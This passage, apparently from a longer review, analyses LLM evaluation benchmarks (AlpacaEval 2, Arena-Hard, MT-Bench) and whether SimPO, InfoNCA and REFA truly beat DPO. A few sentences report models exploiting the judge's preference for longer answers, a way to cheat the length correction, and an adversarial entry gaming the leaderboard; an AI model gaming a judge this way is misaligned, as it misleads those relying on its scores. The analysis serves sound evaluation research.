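| text-davinci-001 | 15.2 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores of text-davinci-001 come from *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu. GPT-4 nearly always beat text-davinci-003 and usually lost to GPT-4 Turbo. Similarly, the win rates of 90 to 92% that Chen and colleagues report for InfoNCA are from AlpacaEval 1, so they are not evidence that their models were better than SimPO models that scored 20 to 50% on AlpacaEval 2.

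No formula converts an AlpacaEval 1 win rate into an AlpacaEval 2 win rate. If each model had a single strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger opponent would lower every model's log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the same amount. But from AlpacaEval 1 to the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4's log-odds fell by 4.2 and Alpaca-7B's by 2.6. The ranking of models can also change. Alpaca-7B was well ahead of text-davinci-001 on AlpacaEval 1, but the two are nearly level on the raw win rate of AlpacaEval 2, and text-davinci-001 leads on LC. The new judge may have contributed to these changes, as well as the new comparison model.

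### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

Both people and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. The AlpacaEval team measured how often different annotators agreed with the majority verdict of human raters. A single human agreed 65.7% of the time, AlpacaEval 1's judge 69.2%, and a rule that always chose the longer answer 62.2%. Length can therefore predict human preferences quite well, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it may stop doing so once developers optimise their models for the benchmark.

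Their correction models the judge's preference with a logistic regression. Because the comparison model is fixed, its own parameters can be absorbed into those of the tested model $m$, which leaves

$$q_{m,x} = \sigma\Big(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta_{m,x}}{s_m} + \psi_m\, g_x\Big)$$

Here $q_{m,x}$ is the predicted preference for the tested model's answer to prompt $x$. The three terms in the brackets are:

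- **Model.** $\theta_m$ measures how good the tested model is compared with the comparison model, apart from the effects of length and of the particular prompt.
- **Length.** $\Delta_{m,x}$ is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the comparison model's, and $s_m$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from becoming longer still. $\phi_m$ is the strength of the effect.
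- **Prompt difficulty.** $g_x$ is high for prompts that the comparison model handles relatively badly, and $\psi_m$ sets how much this matters for the tested model.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulties $g_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together, with $\psi_m$ fixed at one. They then held these values fixed and fitted $\theta_m$, $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change older scores.

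To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the prompts:

$$\text{LC}_m = \frac{100}{805} \sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m + \psi_m\, g_x\big)$$

The formula keeps two useful properties of the raw win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of $w$ into $100 - w$.

### A worked example of length control

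Suppose the regression for some model gives $\theta_m = -0.8$, $\phi_m = 0.9$ and $\psi_m = 1$, and $s_m$ is 600 characters. Three of its prompts might look like this:

| Difficulty $g_x$ | Length difference | Length term | Preference with length | Preference without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +900 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0 | +300 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| −0.6 | +600 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
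| **Average** | | | **0.46** | **0.32** |

On the first prompt, the sum in the brackets is −0.8 + 0.81 + 0.6 = 0.61 with the length term and −0.2 without it. The model looks almost as good as the comparison model before the correction and clearly worse after it. For a model whose answers are usually shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, the correction raises the score instead.

The LC win rate is thus a prediction about answers that the model didn't write. To make it, the regression estimates the effect of length from how the difference in length between the model's answers and the comparison model's varies across prompts. If the model's answers are 2,000 characters longer on average, with a standard deviation of 500, the length feature is close to 1 on nearly every prompt, and the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from the model's quality.

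In such cases the regression attributes most of the effect to the model term, because Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$. They added it because a developer could otherwise cheat by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, while the LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, still more than three times the raw rate.

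### Does length control work?

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Ideally, neither request would change the score much.

| | Concise: WR | Concise: LC | Standard: WR | Standard: LC | Detailed: WR | Detailed: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
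| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

The correction removes nearly all of the effect for Mixtral and much of it for the others. Across the models, the standard deviation over the three requests fell from about 25% of the score to 10%. However, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its LC by 5 points, about as much as SimPO's advantage over DPO in the Mistral-Instruct set-up. Some of this gain may be real, because asking for detail can add useful content as well as length.

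The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. An open Mistral model trained with DPO, which submitted the best of 16 answers to each prompt, averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

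The other main evidence for length control is agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The bootstrap p-value for the difference is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard tries to distinguish models better by using harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving. They kept only prompts with at least six of these qualities, from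 topics whose prompts averaged at least five. The benchmark has 500 prompts, two from each of 250 such topics.

The comparison model is GPT-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but it first writes its own solution to the prompt, then rates the two answers on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. A big loss lowers a model's win rate more than a narrow one. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry model converts these into a win rate.

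A score of 50% on Arena-Hard is therefore not equivalent to 50% on AlpacaEval 2, because Arena-Hard has harder prompts and a weaker baseline. Its baseline, GPT-4-0314, has a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 35.3% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

The ordinary Arena-Hard score doesn't correct for length. Li, Chiang and colleagues later added an optional "style control", which works like AlpacaEval's regression but corrects for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. When they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detailed answers, its ordinary score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but its style-controlled score fell from 41.7 to 39.8.

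### MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and usually doesn't use a comparison model. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the average grade.

This score hardly separates models of similar quality. Li, Chiang and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for 20 well-known models and counted the pairs whose intervals did not overlap:

| | AlpacaEval 2 LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
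|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, with two turns each |
| Comparison model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | none |
| Verdict | probability | five-point preference | grade from 1 to 10 |
| Pairs of models separated | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |

One reason is the small number of answers. If the grades had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 160 grades would have a standard error of about 0.16, even if the two answers to each question were independent. The difference between Chen and colleagues' InfoNCA models with two and four responses per prompt was 0.25 on this scale. Li, Chiang and colleagues add that prompts that are too simple fail to distinguish between models, because most models answer them well.

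The 20 models in this test ranged from Vicuna-33B to GPT-4 Turbo. Papers on preference optimisation compare models that differ only in their last stage of training, so even AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard probably separate fewer pairs of those models than the table suggests.

### How closely do the benchmarks agree with Chatbot Arena?

The developers of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each report that their own benchmark agrees best with Chatbot Arena. The figures depend on which models and which human votes they use. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) was the first announcement of Arena-Hard, and Li, Chiang and colleagues later published two further comparisons:

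| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval 2 LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 38 models | 0.98 | – | – |
| LMSYS, 20 models | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Li, Chiang and colleagues, all English votes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Li, Chiang and colleagues, hard prompts with style control | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The 98.6% correlation in the abstract of Li, Chiang and colleagues' paper is between Arena-Hard scores and human votes when both have style control, so it doesn't apply to ordinary Arena-Hard scores. AlpacaEval's lower correlation in the later tests may be partly due to the choice of models, since a ranking is harder to reproduce when the models perform similarly.

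MT-Bench has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with Chatbot Arena, but it cannot reliably separate most pairs of models. Rank correlation ignores uncertainty, so a benchmark can put models in roughly the right order without giving good evidence about which of two neighbouring models is better.

Agreement across models from many developers does not establish that a gain of a few points from a new training loss would also show up in human votes. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard", because its users may judge responses more on surface features than on accuracy.

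### What a win rate measures

A win rate estimates how strongly one judge prefers a model's answers to those of one comparison model on one set of prompts. Changing any of these can change the score. Dubois and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with two other judges:

| LC against GPT-4 Turbo, % | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
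| Judge: GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Judge: Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Judge: Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but Mistral Large's win rate varies by 17 points between them. Rankings are less stable on Arena-Hard, where the correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama-3-70B.

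A win rate also doesn't measure correctness. The AlpacaEval judge has no answer key, and the project's documentation warns that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content such as factual accuracy. A win rate doesn't measure safety either, since the benchmark doesn't test for harmful answers. The documentation advises against using AlpacaEval for important decisions such as whether to release a model.

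The AlpacaEval leaderboard shows that a win rate is not a general measure of ability. According to Klu, GPT-4o had an LC win rate of 57.5% in July 2024. By December, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with WPO, another preference optimisation method, had reached 76.7%, but this is weak evidence that it was more capable than GPT-4o.

### The benchmarks in 2026

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down gpt-4-1106-preview, the original judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, on 26 March 2026, along with gpt-4-0314, Arena-Hard's comparison model. OpenAI later listed gpt-4-1106-preview again with a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, but a developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it was already gone. The later list also includes the remaining versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the closest substitutes are due to be shut down too.

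Losing the judge matters much more than losing the comparison models. Both projects store the comparison models' answers, so anyone can still compare new answers with them. They also store many old verdicts, so researchers can recompute published scores. But nobody can get the original judge's verdict on a new model through OpenAI's standard service.

Klu reports that the AlpacaEval toolkit added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025. Arena-Hard 2.0, released in spring 2025, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*. It has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, so its scores are not comparable with those of the first version. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 too, on 14 January 2027.

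The official AlpacaEval leaderboard has not changed since 27 December 2024. Its highest entry is an adversarial one that researchers submitted to show that the benchmark can be gamed. In July 2026, EvalScope's documentation still listed the earlier judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, as the default for AlpacaEval, and EvalScope's version of the benchmark did not compute LC.

A new method's score with GPT-4.1 as the judge therefore cannot be compared directly with the published scores of SimPO or REFA. For a fair comparison, researchers have to use GPT-4.1 to judge the older models' answers too. This is possible where the developers released the answers or the trained models, as Meng and colleagues did with SimPO.

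## How large are the reported gains, and does the objective explain them?

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's length-controlled win rate (LC) is 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's in the four main experiments of Meng and colleagues. In three of the four, SimPO's lead in raw win rate (WR) is also too large to be explained by sampling error. But changing the labeller for the training data affects the scores more than switching from DPO to SimPO does, and changing the learning rate can too. InfoNCA's lead over DPO is close to the sampling error. REFA's largest lead over SimPO comes from a comparison in which the two methods were trained on differently labelled data.

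### SimPO against DPO

Within each set-up, every method started from the same model and learned from the same preference pairs, so the rows of this table differ mainly in the objective and its settings. GPT-4 Turbo graded the MT-Bench answers.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LC, %:** starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
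| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| **WR, %:** DPO | 12.5 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 37.9 |
| SimPO | 20.8 | 34.8 | 20.3 | 40.5 |
| **Arena-Hard, %:** DPO | 10.4 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 33.8 |
| **MT-Bench:** DPO | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| SimPO | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Meng and colleagues summarise these results as leads of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The two maximums come from different set-ups. On Llama-3-Instruct, the strongest of the starting models, SimPO leads by 4.4 points in LC, 2.6 in WR and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, and the two methods tie on MT-Bench. When GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 Turbo graded MT-Bench, they tied in all four set-ups.

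Much of the improvement comes from preference training in general. On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO raised LC by 14.3 points and SimPO by 18.7, so DPO achieved about three quarters of SimPO's gain. The share was also about three quarters on Llama-3-Base, about two thirds on Mistral-Instruct and about half on Mistral-Base.

The experiments also included seven other methods. Six of them (RRHF, SLiC-HF, IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO) had a lower LC than DPO in all four set-ups. The seventh, R-DPO, which adds a term for the difference in length between the two responses, beat DPO by 0.5 to 2.3 points in three set-ups and lost by 0.6 in the fourth. SimPO led its best competitor by 3.6 to 4.8 points. This lead is more notable because most of the other methods brought no benefit over DPO once the same team had tuned all of them, although that team had also developed SimPO.

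Answer length explains why SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 differs between raw win rate (WR) and length-controlled win rate (LC). In the first three set-ups, SimPO's answers were 26%, 21% and 13% longer than DPO's, and its lead is larger in WR. On Llama-3-Instruct, its answers were 3% shorter, and its lead is larger in LC.

Arena-Hard's ordinary score has no length correction, and SimPO's lead on it follows the same pattern:

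| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's lead on Arena-Hard, points | 6.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| SimPO's answer length relative to DPO's | +11% | +4% | +25% | −5% |

SimPO's lead is largest where it lengthened the answers most and smallest where it shortened them. Four set-ups are too few to show that length caused the leads, and a better answer may need to be longer. Still, Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers. CPO beat SimPO on that benchmark with Mistral-Instruct (22.6% against 21.0%), and CPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

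The SimPO paper also argues that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate (LC) is higher than its raw win rate (WR). LC is higher in three set-ups but not on Mistral-Instruct, where LC is 32.1% and WR is 34.8%. The comparison is also a weak test, because LC tends to exceed WR when a model's answers are shorter than those of GPT-4 Turbo, which average 2,049 characters. SimPO's answers average 1,795 to 1,868 characters in the three set-ups and 2,193 on Mistral-Instruct. A model can therefore write much longer answers than its DPO counterpart and still have a higher LC than WR.

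### Sampling error

Another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different win rate on AlpacaEval 2. If the judge's average preference is $w$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance across prompts is at most $w(1-w)$, so the standard error of the win rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{805}}$$

For SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, $w$ is 0.405 and the limit on the standard error is 1.73 points, compared with 1.71 for DPO. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be at most $\sqrt{1.73^2 + 1.71^2} \approx 2.4$ points.

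Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation for each win rate in an appendix. The values, between 0.7 and 1.4 points, are the right size for the error of an average over 805 prompts. They are somewhat below the limit because the judge returns a probability, which is often not close to 0 or 1. Combining them in the same way gives the last row of this table:

| Points | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
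|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's lead in WR | 8.3 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Largest possible standard error | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Standard error from reported values | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

By the reported values, SimPO's lead is about five standard errors in both Mistral set-ups, three on Llama-3-Base and only 1.3 on Llama-3-Instruct. The usual threshold for significance is about two. Similarly, the 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard overlap only on Llama-3-Instruct (30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO).

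These calculations treat the two models as if they had answered different prompts. In fact both answered the same ones, and a prompt on which one model does badly against GPT-4 Turbo is probably hard for the other as well. With standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two models' preferences, the error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the two win rates would reduce the standard error of the difference on Llama-3-Instruct from 2.0 to 1.4 points, making the lead of 2.6 points equal to 1.9 standard errors. The lead would become significant at a correlation of about 0.55. Testing this requires the verdicts on individual prompts, because the correlation can't be calculated from the standard deviations of the two win rates.

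The appendix does not report a standard error for the length-controlled (LC) win rate. If it is similar to the raw win rate's, the 4.4-point LC lead on Llama-3-Instruct is a little over two standard errors, even without pairing.

These errors show how much a comparison between two finished models would change with new prompts, but they don't include the variation between training runs. Retraining with the data in a different random order would produce a different model, and Meng and colleagues give only one score per method and set-up. The best available indication of this variation comes from Li and colleagues, who retrained SimPO on Mistral-Base and got an LC 3.8 points below the original's. This gap is as large as SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Base. Unintended differences in software or settings may have contributed to it as well as chance, but those also affect anyone who tries to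 reproduce a result.

SimPO had the higher LC in all four set-ups, which is harder to attribute to chance than a lead in just one. The average size of its lead over repeated runs is much less certain.

### InfoNCA against DPO

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. They used the first version of AlpacaEval. The table includes the two versions of DPO that use all four responses, one with three pairs per prompt and the other with six.

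| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1, % | Win rate over DPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9 | – |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.6 | – |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA leads ordinary DPO by 0.29 points on MT-Bench and by 1.75 points on AlpacaEval 1 before rounding. The unpaired standard error of the difference is at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 1, and would be about 0.22 on MT-Bench if single grades had a standard deviation of 2 points. Each lead is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. The two leads are somewhat more convincing together than separately, but NCA beats DPO only on MT-Bench and scores slightly below it on AlpacaEval 1.

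Chen and colleagues don't say who judged the last column. It was most likely people, since the caption mentions human preference, the text describes a human study on MT-Bench's prompts, and an appendix shows the raters' screen with two answers side by side. They don't give the number of verdicts either, but the percentages suggest 160. The four values other than 50 each correspond to a whole number out of 160 (93, 77, 91 and 95), and MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each.

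With 160 verdicts, the standard error near 50% is about 4 points. InfoNCA's 56.9% is 1.7 standard errors above 50%, and NCA's 59.4% is 2.4 above it. DPO with three pairs did better than InfoNCA by only two verdicts. If the raters gave one verdict per question and counted ties as half, the percentages would look the same, but the standard errors could be larger.

This column weakens the claim that InfoNCA uses four responses better than DPO can. Chen and colleagues conclude that combining DPO losses is inferior. Both automatic benchmarks favour InfoNCA over the three-pair version of DPO, but the human comparison does not, and none of the differences is large enough to show which method is better. This fits the mathematics, because the two losses are nearly the same at InfoNCA's default setting.

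The DPO baseline is labelled Zephyr-β, the name of a public chat model, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the InfoNCA and NCA models themselves using QLoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They say they used the same training procedure for KTO and IPO but don't mention DPO there. The DPO model may therefore have been trained differently, which could have favoured either side.

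In the experiment on the number of responses, InfoNCA with two responses is practically DPO at the default $\alpha$. It scores 7.38 and 90.7%, almost the same as the baseline, so the procedure probably doesn't explain InfoNCA's lead.

Removing the reference model from the InfoNCA objective had a much larger effect. When Chen and colleagues used $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the implicit reward, without length normalisation, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65, below the starting model's 6.45. The KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.47 to 4.39. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term brought the score back up to 7.15. NCA's score fell less without the reference model, from 7.52 to 5.82.

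A badly chosen objective can thus ruin a model. A loss of three points on this scale is too large to be sampling error, and the differences among objectives that train stably are about a tenth of that. The failure is also consistent with the result for SimPO without length normalisation, which scored below DPO.

### The labeller's effect

The labeller in the Instruct set-ups was PairRM, a small ranking model. Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, as the labeller:

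| | LC, PairRM | LC, ArmoRM | WR, PairRM | WR, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 37.9 | 47.5 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 40.5 | 47.5 |

Changing the labeller raised DPO's LC by 7.9 points, whereas switching from DPO to SimPO with PairRM's labels raised LC by 4.4. DPO with the better labels also beat SimPO with the worse ones, by 3.5 points in LC and 7 in WR. Every method gained from the better labels, from 1 point for KTO to 11.2 for IPO. IPO had been well behind R-DPO but nearly caught up with it. The ranking of objectives therefore depends partly on the data used to compare them.

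SimPO's 9-point gain is not entirely due to the labels, because Meng and colleagues also changed its hyperparameters for the new data. They raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and the target margin $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3. Both new values are outside the ranges they list for tuning the main experiments.

A preference loss gets information about quality only from the labels. If the labeller prefers the worse of two responses, both DPO and SimPO make that response more likely relative to the better one. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), which reuses both datasets, describes PairRM as a weak reward model and suggests that its pairs differ less in quality, since a weak labeller often misses the best and worst of the five responses. Part of the gain could also arise because the labeller's preferences happen to resemble the judge's.

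With ArmoRM's labels, DPO and SimPO have the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval, 47.5%. SimPO's 5.5-point lead in length-controlled win rate therefore comes entirely from the correction for length, since its answers average 1,777 characters and DPO's average 2,000. If AlpacaEval's regression estimates the effect of length correctly, SimPO's answers are better than DPO's at equal length. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 36.5%, DPO 35.2% and IPO 36.6%.

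Meng and colleagues conclude that the differences between algorithms shrink as the starting model and the data improve. Their experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a stronger model that they also trained on ArmoRM's labels, supports this for Arena-Hard but not for LC:

| | LC, % | Arena-Hard, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 |
| SimPO, learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 58.3 |
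| SimPO, learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁷ (released model) | 72.4 | 59.1 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 58.3 |

All three SimPO models have a higher length-controlled win rate than the DPO model, by 3.2 to 4.6 points. On Arena-Hard, the DPO model scores higher than two of them and is almost level with the third.

### REFA and MPO against copied baselines

Gupta and colleagues compare REFA with scores that they copied from earlier papers. In this table the DPO, MPO and SimPO rows are copied, and each cell gives LC and then WR:

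| LC / WR, % | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 18.2 / 15.5 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 40.3 / 37.9 |
| MPO | 20.3 / 14.9 | 20.1 / 15.6 | – | – |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 | 22.0 / 20.3 | 32.1 / 34.8 | 44.7 / 40.5 |
| REFA-InfoNCA | 20.4 / 19.1 | 22.8 / 17.1 | 30.2 / 32.1 | 42.8 / 43.5 |
| REFA-1vsk | 20.4 / 19.1 | 25.5 / 21.0 | 33.1 / 36.3 | 49.6 / 50.2 |
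| REFA-Dynamic | 22.8 / 20.4 | 25.6 / 23.1 | 32.5 / 34.6 | 49.7 / 50.7 |
| W-REFA | 24.6 / 23.0 | 26.6 / 24.2 | – | – |

MPO's LC win rate is 5.2 points higher than DPO's on Mistral-Base and 1.9 points higher on Llama-3-Base, where their raw win rates are nearly the same. MPO scores below SimPO in both set-ups, although it trains on more responses per prompt.

The two Base set-ups test REFA more fairly, because all the methods there use UltraFeedback's original responses and GPT-4's scores. W-REFA, the weighted form, leads SimPO by 3.1 and 4.6 points in LC win rate. Its leads in raw win rate are 2.2 and 3.9 points, with an unpaired standard error of at most 2.1, so neither quite reaches significance. REFA-Dynamic's raw win rate is slightly below SimPO's on Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct, although Gupta and colleagues claim that it consistently outperforms all baselines.

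Even in the Base set-ups, SimPO and REFA differ in more than the objective. SimPO learned from two responses per prompt and REFA from larger groups, so REFA had more training data. Gupta and colleagues say they trained their own SFT models, but they copied the SFT scores in the table from the SimPO experiments. The table therefore doesn't show whether REFA started from models as good as SimPO's.

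The Instruct set-ups are harder to interpret. REFA-Dynamic's 49.7% on Llama-3-Instruct looks like a gain of 5 points over SimPO's 44.7%, but the training data differ in three ways:

- **Labeller.** The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored the responses for REFA. PairRM ranked them for SimPO.
- **Number of responses.** REFA learned from the best two and the worst two of five responses, and SimPO from the best one and the worst one.
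- **Sampling.** Gupta and colleagues sampled the responses at a temperature of 1.0, and Meng and colleagues at 0.8. A higher temperature gives more varied responses.

The labeller alone could account for the whole gain, since ArmoRM's labels raised DPO's LC by 7.9 points. The SimPO model trained on ArmoRM's labels is a closer but still inexact comparison. It has a higher LC than REFA-Dynamic (53.7% against 49.7%) but a lower raw win rate (47.5% against 50.7%) and a lower Arena-Hard score (36.5% against 44.7%). DPO with ArmoRM's labels comes within 1.5 points of REFA-Dynamic in LC. Isolating the effect of the objective would require training SimPO and DPO on the Skywork-labelled responses.

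Comparisons within the REFA family are more informative, because Gupta and colleagues used the same data for its variants. On Llama-3-Instruct, REFA-Dynamic's raw win rate is 7.2 points higher than REFA-InfoNCA's, almost three standard errors, so the choice of objective, together with its settings, seems to matter here.

Using a group of chosen responses is probably not the reason for REFA-Dynamic's gains, although the method's design suggests it is. REFA-1vsk uses only the single best response, and replacing it with REFA-Dynamic changed LC by +2.4 points on Mistral-Base, +0.1 on Llama-3-Base, −0.6 on Mistral-Instruct and +0.1 on Llama-3-Instruct. The group therefore helped clearly only on Mistral-Base. On Llama-3-Instruct, REFA-1vsk had an LC of 49.6%, compared with 42.8% for REFA-InfoNCA. If InfoNCA's targets are close to 1 and 0, these two losses differ only in the extra weight on rejected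 responses. That weight, softer targets or unequal tuning could explain the difference.

REFA's highest scores come from three rounds of training on Llama-3-Instruct, with the latest model generating new responses in each round. It reached a length-controlled win rate (LC) of 52.2% and a raw win rate (WR) of 60.3%. The baseline, SPPO, also trains in rounds, and its copied scores are 38.8% LC and 39.9% WR. REFA's WR is about 8 points higher than its LC, which suggests that its final answers were longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

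Copying also passes on errors. On Llama-3-Base, the main results of Meng and colleagues and their own appendix assign the same three pairs of AlpacaEval scores to different methods:

| LC / WR, % | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 12.1 / 10.1 | 10.8 / 8.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 12.3 / 13.7 | 12.1 / 10.1 |
| CPO | 10.8 / 8.1 | 12.3 / 13.7 |

The appendix is probably right. It lists CPO's answers as the longest in that set-up, at 2,495 characters, and long answers would explain a raw win rate higher than the length-controlled one. Gupta and colleagues copied the version from the main results. The mix-up doesn't affect DPO or SimPO, but retraining the three baselines might have revealed it.

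### Tuning budgets

A method can also gain an advantage if its developers try more settings for it. Meng and colleagues warn that earlier work may have underestimated careful tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak. They therefore tuned every method and searched over four learning rates for each. The ranges they list allow the following numbers of configurations, if they ran every combination:

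| | Settings specific to the method | Configurations with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 values of $\beta$ | 12 |
| R-DPO | 3 of $\beta$, 4 of $\alpha$ | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 of $\lambda$, 4 of its margin | 64 |
| SimPO | 2 of $\beta$, 6 of $\gamma$ | 48 |

Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose all of a method's configurations were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of 12 would then exceed the true value by 2.3 points on average, and the best of 48 by 3.1. SimPO's larger grid would give it a lead of about 0.8 points from noise alone. In practice the errors are correlated, because all models answer the same prompts, so the effect should be smaller. A larger grid is also more likely to contain a setting that really is better.

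A larger hyperparameter search is unlikely to explain all of SimPO's lead over DPO, which is 3.8 to 6.4 LC points. R-DPO was tuned over as many configurations as SimPO, but its LC ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above. SLiC-HF was tuned over more configurations than either and did worse than DPO.

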